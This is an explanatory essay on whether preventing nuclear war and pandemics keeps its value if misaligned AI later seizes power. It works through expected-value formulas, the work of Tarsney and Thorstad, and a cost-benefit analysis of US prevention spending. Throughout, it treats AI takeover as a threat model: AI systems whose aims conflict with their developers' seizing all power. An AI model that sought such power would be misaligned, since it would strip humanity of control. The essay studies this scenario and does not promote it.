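# The value of preventing nuclear war and pandemics if misaligned AI later takes over

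## The claim and the terms needed to state it

A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could kill billions of people. Governments, foundations and researchers try to make both less likely through crisis hotlines between nuclear powers, vaccines against the most dangerous families of viruses and stricter safety rules for laboratories. The value of this work depends partly on what happens afterwards. Some people who compare global problems expect misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose aims conflict with their developers' intentions, to seize power within years or decades. They argue that if this happens, preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic beforehand is worth little, because the benefits would last only until the takeover.

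This claim is narrower than "AI is the most important problem". People who make the takeover argument believe that a coming takeover lowers the value of preventing wars and pandemics, not just its value relative to AI safety work. Someone can believe that a dollar does more good in AI safety than in pandemic preparedness without believing that pandemic preparedness has become less valuable.

### The argument, step by step

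1. In some futures, misaligned AI takes over in T years.
2. Takeover ends or ruins everything that people hoped to protect by preventing a war or a pandemic.
3. So in those futures, prevention buys at most T years.
4. So in those futures, prevention is worth little.

T is the number of remaining years, counted from the date of the averted catastrophe to the takeover. A takeover world is a future in which a takeover happens unless another catastrophe comes first.

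Step 1 is hard to deny as stated, since a single possible future is enough to make it true. The disagreement is about how probable takeover worlds are and how long T is in them, which affects how widely the conclusion applies. If someone puts the chance of takeover at 30%, prevention keeps its value in the other 70% of cases, whether or not steps 2 to 4 hold.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which faces two objections. A takeover might leave people alive, with lives worth having. A world run by AI might also contain something valuable even with no people in it, for instance if the AI systems have good lives of their own.

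Step 3 treats the date of the takeover as fixed. But a nuclear war would wreck chip factories and power grids, and might delay advanced AI by years. It might also leave the world poorer, more suspicious, and worse at handling AI. If preventing the war changes when a takeover comes, or whether it comes at all, T is the wrong measure of the value of preventing the war.

Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3 alone, because "at most T years" is a length of time and "little" is a judgement about value. Billions of people would live through those years. A defender therefore needs a further claim, for example that it is only a small loss to die a few years before everyone would have died anyway.

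### What a takeover takes away

In a misaligned AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, whether or not people survive. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and describes the end point as the irreversible disempowerment of humanity. An AI system that sought power but gained less than this would be more like a strong state with its own interests, which other states can still resist.

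The definition leaves the death toll open, and people who make the argument tend to run three outcomes together:

- Everyone dies.
- Some or all people live on without power, in conditions anywhere from comfortable to terrible.
- Humanity loses its long-term future, meaning whatever later generations would have done over thousands or millions of years.

Humanity could lose its long-term future while everyone alive today lives to old age. That possibility matters a great deal to a 30-year-old who wants to know whether surviving a pandemic is worth it.

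The bleakest view makes step 2 very strong. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, reports that MIRI's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe", meaning human extinction, if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Other sources are vaguer about who dies. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a single probability for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. A respondent who expected everyone to die could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to live under machine rule.

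At one point, Shulman and Thornley count every existential catastrophe from AI as a mass killing, which the term doesn't require. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with his figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and conclude that the risk of some event killing five billion people or more over a century is at least 17%.

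### Killing billions and ending humanity

A global catastrophe is an event that kills billions of people, from which humanity may still recover. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Shulman and Thornley explain that, as Ord uses the term, a collapse is not existential if humanity recovers, even after many millennia. So a nuclear war could kill most people alive without being an existential catastrophe.

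The difference matters because preventing a global catastrophe mainly saves the people it would have killed, while preventing an existential one also saves everything that might have come later. A takeover is more likely to remove this second benefit than the first.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear war could be existential. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says flatly that it could not. But in October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health judged that two threats had "extinction potential" before 2100, according to Dockrill (2026) in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. These were nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to make bioweapons. The commission placed naturally occurring pandemics in a lower tier, alongside obesity and smoking.

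Much of the disagreement is about food, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and kill most crops. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman expects fewer warheads, a smaller chance of nuclear winter and more successful emergency food measures, but still estimates billions of deaths. Some atmospheric scientists doubt that the cooling would be so severe. The Commission defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, according to *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026). Even 5.5 billion deaths would leave more than two billion people alive, so someone can accept the famine estimate and still think extinction very unlikely.

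### How likely these catastrophes are

No event on this scale has happened in modern times, so the estimates are judgements. Ord's are the usual starting point. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and about 3% for engineered pandemics, which start from a pathogen modified in a laboratory. Each figure assumes that no other existential catastrophe comes first, so it covers a full century without an AI takeover. A takeover during that century would leave less time for either event to happen first.

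Later estimates come mostly from surveys. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For fear of spreading dangerous information, the organisers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey, reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on nuclear war. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar at the Harvard Kennedy School in October 2025, gave median estimates for the same question.

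| Event | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war | 100 years | about 5% (Ord); about 3% (Shulman and Thornley) | Shulman and Thornley |
| Thermonuclear war, with at least 30 large weapons detonated abroad | before 2070 | 11% (Metaculus, a forecasting site, 2025) | Shulman and Thornley |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | by 2045 | 5% (experts); 1% (superforecasters) | Belfer Center |
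| Engineered pathogen cuts world population by at least 10% in five years | by 2100 | 7.6% (derived from Metaculus, 2025) | Shulman and Thornley |
| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe on about that scale | by 2100 | 3% (experts); 0.8% (superforecasters) | *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | by 2100 | 1% (experts); 0.01% (superforecasters) | *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* |

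For extinction by an engineered pathogen, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and Ord's broader figure for existential risk is higher than either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, with incentives to share good arguments, left both groups' estimates roughly unchanged. The Lancet Commission's odds come from the same tournament, as *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) points out, so they are not an independent estimate.

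The nuclear estimates also differ more than they seem to. Shulman and Thornley describe Ord's 5% as roughly in line with other published estimates, including Rodriguez's 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. But 0.38% a year, held constant, compounds to about 32% over a century. Part of the gap may come from Ord's restriction to "full-scale" war. Even a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, which Bunn (2026) uses as an example in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, compounds to nearly 10% over a century. Bunn's list of recent dangers includes the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, the first large-scale exchange of air, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

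AI could raise the pandemic figures by helping people make pathogens they could not make alone. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gain certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The respondents did not expect those abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same survey, notes that models already had some of them. The experts estimated that mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, together with safeguards in the models, would bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

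A laboratory trial was then more reassuring. The nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast before the trial was 27% for the group with models. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models.

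An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is tens of thousands of times smaller than a global catastrophe. The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may not carry over to the largest pandemics, because a pathogen that kills billions is probably much harder to make.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, comes closer to the right scale because it covers any event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such an event by 2100 from any cause, and 10% for one related to AI. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. That leaves perhaps five percentage points for nuclear war, pandemics without AI and all other causes, though the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The assumption of rapid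 progress suits the present question because AI advances fast in takeover worlds with a short T. However, the categories overlap. A plague that terrorists design with AI is both a pandemic and an AI-related catastrophe, and it need not lead to a takeover.

### Expected value

Prevention usually lowers the probability of a catastrophe that was not certain to happen. The standard way to value that reduction is to use expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad the outcome is, then adding up the results.

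*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a scenario in which AI enables many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, raising the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). A safeguard that cancelled the increase would save 12,000 lives a year in expectation, even though 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic without it.

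A takeover some years later changes how much each of those 1.4 million people loses by dying now, which is one side of the multiplication. The other side, the 0.85 points for this year, stays the same.

A familiar weakness of the method is that a vast outcome can dominate the sum, however improbable it is. Bernard lists 18 premises that one popular case for the overwhelming importance of existential risk may need, and thinks it reasonable to doubt that they all hold. He writes that anyone who relies on that case alone must be comfortable letting chances below 1% drive their decisions.

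### Whose lives count

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, here those already alive. Nuclear war is terrible because it would kill them, starve them or take their families. People who might have been born in 2150 do not count, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. Shulman and Thornley don't defend this view as a moral theory, but they argue that the deaths of present people justify spending far more on prevention than governments do now, even if future generations do not matter at all. On such a view, a takeover reduces the value of prevention only by removing the years that people now alive would have had after it, since the distant future was never part of that value.

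On an impersonal view, the existence of additional good lives also counts, including the lives of possible future beings. Extinction is then far worse than eight billion deaths, because it also prevents all later lives. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Bernard quotes, suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this premise would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept it. The argument about takeover also looks strongest on the impersonal view. If nearly all the value of averting extinction lies in later centuries, and a takeover eliminates that value, then the remaining T years are worth only a small fraction of what prevention seemed to offer. But someone who counts every good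 life may have to count the lives of AI systems too.

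## How a coming takeover reduces what prevention buys

Suppose the chance of a nuclear conflict is 0.5% each year, independent of other years. If transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) is 50 years away, the chance of a nuclear conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is 7%. Some people who compare global problems conclude from this that short AI timelines make preventing nuclear war less important. The same reasoning applies to engineered pandemics, asteroids and any other catastrophe that could happen first.

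Counting only the catastrophes averted understates how much a takeover reduces the value of prevention. If a catastrophe is averted one year before the takeover, each person the catastrophe would have killed gains only one year of life. An earlier takeover therefore means that prevention averts fewer catastrophes and saves fewer years of life with each one.

### Counting years instead of catastrophes

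Let h be the yearly risk of the catastrophe and T the number of years from today to the takeover. Assume for now that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that the takeover would too. While the risk lasts, the chance that people are still alive after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up those chances from now until T gives the number of years people can expect, which is (1 − e^(−hT))/h. If someone removed the risk completely, people would get all T years. The difference is what prevention buys each person:

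years saved = T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h ≈ hT²/2

The approximation works when hT is small. The chance that the catastrophe strikes before the takeover is then about hT. If it does strike in that period, it comes on average halfway through, so people lose T/2 years. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of hT²/2 years.

Because T is squared, halving the time to takeover leaves a quarter of the benefit. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, moving the takeover from 50 years away to 15 cuts the chance of a catastrophe before the takeover by about two-thirds, but it cuts the years saved by more than nine-tenths, from 5.8 to 0.55.

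Better-grounded estimates of h are available. Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, published by Rethink Priorities, combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasts. It puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, and of any nuclear war at 1.1% a year. The cryptographer Martin Hellman estimates that nuclear deterrence has a roughly 1% chance of failing each year, using a simplified version of the risk analysis that engineers apply to reactors and spacecraft.

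| Years saved per person by removing the risk | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.38%, everyone dies | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 4.5 |
| h = 0.38%, two-thirds of people die | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| h = 1%, everyone dies | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 10.7 |

As an illustration, if a takeover were ten years away and there were a 4% chance of a war killing everyone before then, removing that risk would give each person about ten extra weeks of life on average.

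Hardly anyone expects such a war to kill everyone, so the ten weeks must be multiplied by the share of people it would kill. Rodriguez estimates 5.5 billion deaths, about two-thirds of humanity, which reduces the ten weeks to six or seven per person. That is still about a billion life-years across everyone alive.

The scaling is rough because it ignores what the survivors would go through. The scaling factor also has to match the risk in question. The 1.1% figure covers nuclear war of any kind, including limited exchanges that would kill far fewer people, so multiplying it by two-thirds would overstate the benefit.

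Nobody knows T, and that uncertainty raises the expected benefit of prevention. Suppose the takeover is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 35. The average wait is 20 years, for which the table gives 0.74 years saved. But averaging the years saved in the two cases gives about 1.1, because the 35-year wait raises the figure by much more than the 5-year wait lowers it. Using a single best guess for T in the formula therefore gives an answer that is somewhat too low.

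### Measures that start late or stop early

The formula also assumes that someone removes the risk today and that it does not return before the takeover. Real measures take time to set up, and many lapse.

If a measure starts to work only after D years, it saves about h(T − D)²/2 years per person. For example, a vaccine programme that needs five years of preparation saves a quarter as many years as one that is ready today if the takeover is ten years away, and none if it is five years away.

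A measure that works at once but lapses after P years saves about h(PT − P²/2), which is roughly hT for a single year of protection. As T shrinks, the value of keeping a crisis hotline staffed this year falls in proportion to T, while the value of a permanent solution falls in proportion to T². A coming takeover therefore favours quick, temporary measures over slow, lasting ones.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán builds a year-by-year model that can handle cases like these. Each year, the world either ends, with some probability, or survives and adds that year's value to the total. The value of an action is the difference between the expected total with the action and without it. The model also allows for a known end date, which can represent a takeover. With h at 0.38% and an end date ten years away, it gives 0.21 years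 saved, slightly more than the 0.19 above, because it counts the whole year as lost if a catastrophe happens during it.

In one of the report's examples, the value of prevention depends heavily on when the world ends. Extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, then 0.01% a year, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the world instead ends after ten years, the same action is worth about 0.04 years, or 16 days. The action prevents the same catastrophes in both cases, but only about 90 of the 5,117 expected years in the original example fall in the first century, so nearly all the value it protects comes too late for anyone in a takeover world to benefit.

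Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most actions last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing a little later. This 50-year limit hardly matters when T is 10 or 20.

### Takeover as a nullifying event

Philosophers have studied a more general form of this problem. Longtermists hold that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether anyone can predict such effects well enough for this to be true.

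He considers actions that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. A nullifying event is anything that later makes it irrelevant whether the action succeeded, and it is exogenous if its probability doesn't depend on which action someone chose. If pandemic research saves civilisation and a war destroys it 5,000 years later, the research stops producing value at that point. A nullifying event can also be good. If a pandemic wipes out humanity but another intelligent species later evolves and builds a civilisation, the world contains a civilisation from then on whether or not the pandemic was prevented.

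The expected value of the action is then

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is how much the action raises the chance that civilisation exists when the distant future begins, V(t) is the value civilisation produces per year, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The rate works like a discount rate, since it shrinks the value of each later year by the chance that something has already wiped out the difference.

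Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 QALYs (30 per life). Research on pandemic prevention would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low estimate. The research is the better use of the money if r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year and humanity goes on to settle other star systems. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year. That threshold rises to 0.6% a year with more generous assumptions about the research and about the value of life on Earth in the far future.

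Tarsney's r, the rate of nullifying events, doesn't cover a misaligned takeover in the 2030s or 2040s, even though such a takeover looks like a clear example of one. r applies only to the distant future, which he starts a thousand years from now, in 3022. He draws the line where people no longer have detailed information about the effects of their actions and can predict only general trends.

A coming takeover affects p. If a takeover is going to end civilisation in 2040 whether or not there is a pandemic in 2035, then pandemic research can't change whether civilisation exists in 3022. In a takeover world, p is therefore zero, and so is the whole product, however low r would have been. This assumes that prevention doesn't affect the takeover, and that a world run by AI doesn't count as a civilisation worth protecting, although Tarsney's description, "an intelligent civilization", could well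 include one.

For simplicity, Tarsney also sets the near-term benefits of pandemic research at zero. This makes little difference when nearly all the value lies in the distant future. But if misaligned AI later takes over, the near-term benefits are the only ones left, and his comparison leaves them out.

Public health also loses value in these worlds. A child saved by a vitamin programme today gets 10 more years of life instead of 30 if everyone dies in 10 years, so $1 million buys about 3,300 QALYs instead of 10,000. To match that, $1 million of pandemic research would have to lower the chance of an extinction-level pandemic during those ten years by about 1 in 9 million (using Tarsney's 6 billion QALYs per year for the whole world, and an average of five years saved). This is far above the very low figure in his main calculation, but close to the most optimistic estimate he mentions,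 1 in 10 million per $1 million. That estimate covers extinction from every source over a much longer period, however, so on these numbers public health probably does more good per dollar when T is 10. Its advantage is much smaller than it would appear if we shortened the benefits of prevention but not the benefits of everything else.

### Why high risk doesn't make prevention more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, contrary to intuition, greater danger to humanity often doesn't make reducing that danger more important. He starts with a simple model from Toby Ord, in which each century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction.

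Under these assumptions, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Survival brings this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. So the action is worth

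f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.2 points, but survival is then worth fifty centuries, so the cut is worth the same. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth at most one century.

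Prevention looks even less valuable in a high-risk world if reductions are measured in percentage points instead of fractions of the existing risk. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century. The paper also considers cases where later centuries are more valuable than the present one. This raises the value of prevention, but it widens the gap between its value in safe and dangerous worlds, because the extra value comes late and people in dangerous worlds seldom survive that long.

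This is consistent with the hT²/2 formula, in which the years saved rise with h, because r and h measure different risks. In Thorstad's model, r includes every risk, so a higher r also means a shorter future. In the formula, h is only the risk that prevention removes, and the period ends with the takeover, which prevention leaves in place. A century is also too coarse a unit for a takeover that may be ten years away, which is one of the reasons Muñoz Morán gives for working in years.

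### Background risk in biosecurity estimates

People who work on one threat tend to calculate the value of preventing it as if the others did not exist. Thorstad (2023) lists this as one of the three errors in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and reworks a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to show how much it matters.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie imagined that the world spends $250 billion on biosecurity and cuts the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. They multiplied these life-years by the cut in risk to estimate the cost of each life-year saved. Most of their estimates were well below the tens of thousands of dollars that governments routinely pay for a year of life.

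But ten billion people will be alive for the next million years only if no other catastrophe wipes them out. Thorstad splits the total risk per century, r, into a biological part, b, and a background part that biosecurity doesn't reduce. The programme then adds 10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)) expected life-years. He also points out that the original estimate assumes today's spending lowers biological risk in every future century. If the spending lowers only this century's risk, the gain drops to 10^12 × 0.01b/r. The table shows his results for a total risk of 20% per century, roughly what Ord and several other researchers estimate.

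| Extinction risk from biology, per century | Original cost per life-year | With background risk | With background risk, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | under $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

He puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per life-year, and most of the corrected figures are well above that. The choice of b still matters at least as much as the correction. With Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics, which is higher than any row in the table, the figure in the last column would be about $170.

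The criticism applies fully in a takeover world, where the background risk amounts to certain death on a fixed date. With the middle row's figures and a takeover in ten years, a 1% cut in biological risk would save between 2,500 and 7,000 life-years in total. Even if governments had spent only a tenth of the $250 billion before the takeover, each life-year would cost between $3.6 million and $10 million.

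That calculation leaves out a lot because it counts only pandemics that kill everyone. If humanity will lose the distant future to AI anyway, a pandemic that kills two-thirds of humanity is about two-thirds as bad as one that kills everybody. Smaller disasters, which are more likely, then deserve a much larger share of the attention. How much larger depends on whose forecasts are right. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought a pandemic that kills about a tenth of humanity was 80 times as likely as one that causes extinction. If they are right, smaller disasters would account for most of the expected deaths. The experts thought it was only three times as likely, in which case extinction could still account for the larger share.

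### If risk falls later

A standard reply to Thorstad is that the present may be unusually dangerous, and that humanity will be much safer once it has learned to handle its new technologies. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". If this hypothesis is right, surviving the next century or two opens up a very long and safe future, so cutting today's risk is worth far more than one century.

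In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds such a period to his model. The risk is r for N centuries, then drops to a much lower level for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V(safe)

where V(safe) is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term can't exceed the value of one century. The second can be enormous, but only if the dangerous period is short and the safe one really is safe. Take a risk of 20% per century and an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the action is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century, as in the simple model. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to do almost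 anything to get through it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time that is left.

Thorstad doubts that the safe period will come. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce risk a thousandfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model attributes the danger to consumption, when most of the worry is about new technology. Settlements in space would help against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile AI, which could follow people to Mars.

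Still, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply from December 2025, argues that even a modest chance of reaching a state with almost no risk keeps the expected value of prevention very high. On Thorstad's own numbers, the action above is worth 160 centuries if the risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries. If that scenario has a probability of just 1%, the action is worth about 1.6 centuries in expectation, sixteen times what the simple model gives. The same thing happens in Tarsney's model when he allows for uncertainty about r. In an example from Thornley, in *Summary*, tiny probabilities of a vast and stable future in space make pandemic research more than a hundred billion times as valuable as public health. Many people would take such a result as a reason to distrust the method.

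The reply does not apply if AI takes over. It depends on the chance that humanity gets through the dangerous period. In a takeover world that chance is zero, so the large second term disappears. Only the first term remains, and it is too high because it assumes that people who survive the other risks get a full century.

The reply does matter to anyone who isn't sure that a takeover is coming, because it raises the value of prevention in futures without one, and any overall estimate has to include those. Similarly, when Muñoz Morán adds a second dangerous period after the first, the value of reducing risk falls by only about a quarter under his default settings, because humanity has a fair chance of surviving both. If humanity had no chance of surviving the second period, prevention would lose all the value that lies beyond it.

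### Whether the arrival of AI is a clean cut-off

All these calculations assume that efforts to prevent wars and pandemics stop making a difference once AI arrives, which is doubtful for transformative AI in general. The industrial revolution changed nearly everything about how people lived, yet countries, religions and political ideas from before it lasted long afterwards. Early campaigners for democracy or against slavery improved the industrial world, in some ways they could have predicted, without influencing how industry itself developed. Similarly, avoiding a nuclear war in the 2020s could still leave the world better off decades after AI has transformed it.

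The case for a clean cut-off is stronger when the AI is misaligned and seizes power, because far less of what people built may survive. But some doubt remains, and it can greatly change the estimated benefit of prevention, especially if the takeover is soon. If the takeover is five years away, averting someone's death in a war gives that person 2.5 more years of life on average. A 10% chance that the takeover leaves people alive for another 40 years, in reasonable conditions, would add 4 years and more than double the benefit, to 6.5 years. If the takeover is 20 years away, the same chance would raise the benefit only from 10 years to 14.

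## What the remaining years are worth to people now alive

The methods governments use to decide how much to pay for extra years of life also work for the years between an averted catastrophe and a takeover. Shulman and Thornley use these methods to argue that the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes. Their analysis doesn't consider a later takeover, but it is easy to redo with one included.

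### The analysis without a takeover

They propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The pandemic measures include prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, better protective equipment, and a network that monitors rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. The nuclear measures are mostly diplomatic and military decisions, such as taking American missiles off high alert and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. The AI measures are research on safety and governance.

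Nearly all the spending would go to pandemic measures. Pandemic items from the Biden administration's 2023 budget would cost about $176 billion over the decade, and the monitoring network another $122 billion. Nuclear measures and AI measures would cost up to $10 billion each. The total is about $320 billion, but Shulman and Thornley assume $400 billion to be safe.

They assume that the programme would cut the chance that a catastrophe kills at least five billion people this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a thousand worlds like ours adopted the programme, a cut of 0.1 points would prevent such a catastrophe in one of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Both numbers are judgements, and the result is proportional to the one used. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of it.

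The calculation then has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people. If everyone faces the same risk, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
2. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
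3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

The $7 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL). If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death in expectation. Researchers ask people what they would pay, or infer it from what people spend on smoke alarms and the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and $7 million is the bottom of its range.

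Other assumptions are cautious too. The 7% discount rate is the highest that US agencies use for this purpose, and the calculation puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. With the $11.8 million VSL, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point cut in risk, the programme is worth about $8 trillion, over 20 times its cost.

Even the cautious version passes if only people now alive count. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025, and their share of the $646 billion is $517 billion.

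Shulman and Thornley also give a version that counts life-years instead of lives. Preventing the death of the whole American population near the end of the decade would save about 14.58 billion life-years, or 44 per person. They value each at $100,000, roughly what a common American threshold for medical spending would be if anyone had updated it since the mid-1990s. The result is

0.001 × 5/9 × 14.58 billion × $100,000 ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $412 billion

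This is only slightly above the cost, but they consider $100,000 a low value for a year of life and cite research that supports a higher one.

### The same analysis with a takeover

Suppose a takeover kills everyone T years after the averted catastrophe. In the life-year version, each person saved then gets T more years instead of 44. If we ignore the few who would die of other causes before then, each year before the takeover is worth about $9.3 billion if the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 points, and about $47 billion if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points.

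If T is 5 years, the programme is worth $47 billion with the smaller cut in risk and $233 billion with the larger one. If T is 10 years, it is worth $93 billion or $466 billion. The programme costs $400 billion, so it breaks even when T is about 43 years with the smaller cut, or just under nine years with the larger one.

The calculation places the averted catastrophe at the end of the decade, so a T of 5 means a takeover 15 years from now. Because of this assumption, the programme would have no benefit if the takeover came ten years from now, since the lives it saved would end the same day. If the cut in risk is instead spread evenly over the decade, the programme is worth about $74 billion or $370 billion when the takeover is ten years away. This probably overstates the value, because it assumes that the measures work from the first day.

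### Why the two methods disagree

The VSL version still gives $646 billion when T is 5. It would give the same figure if the takeover came the day after the averted catastrophe, because it depends on the number of deaths, not on how long people would otherwise have lived.

The $7 million figure comes from people who expected to live for decades. A 40-year-old who demands extra pay to work on a high roof would lose about 40 years of life in a fatal fall. Nobody has measured how much extra pay the same worker would demand if everyone were going to die in five years.

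A VSL measures how much a country's citizens would pay for a little more safety, given the lives they expect to lead. If most of them don't expect a takeover, $646 billion may accurately reflect their wishes even if one is coming. Counting life-years measures how much extra life they would actually get. Estimating what prevention is worth if AI later takes over therefore requires either counting life-years or using a VSL that takes the takeover into account.

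The simplest adjustment is to reduce the VSL in proportion to the years people have left. Spreading $7 million over 44 years gives about $160,000 a year, so a person with five years left has a VSL of about $800,000. The programme is worth $73 billion if T is 5.

A proportional cut may be too severe, because people often value the first few extra years more than later ones. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this with a curve from health economics that makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Applied to plain years, the curve makes five years worth about 20% as much as 44 years, instead of 11%.

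Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients were trading time for health, not money, so we can't estimate the value of a statistical life from the study. But it is evidence that people with little time left don't treat that time as nearly worthless.

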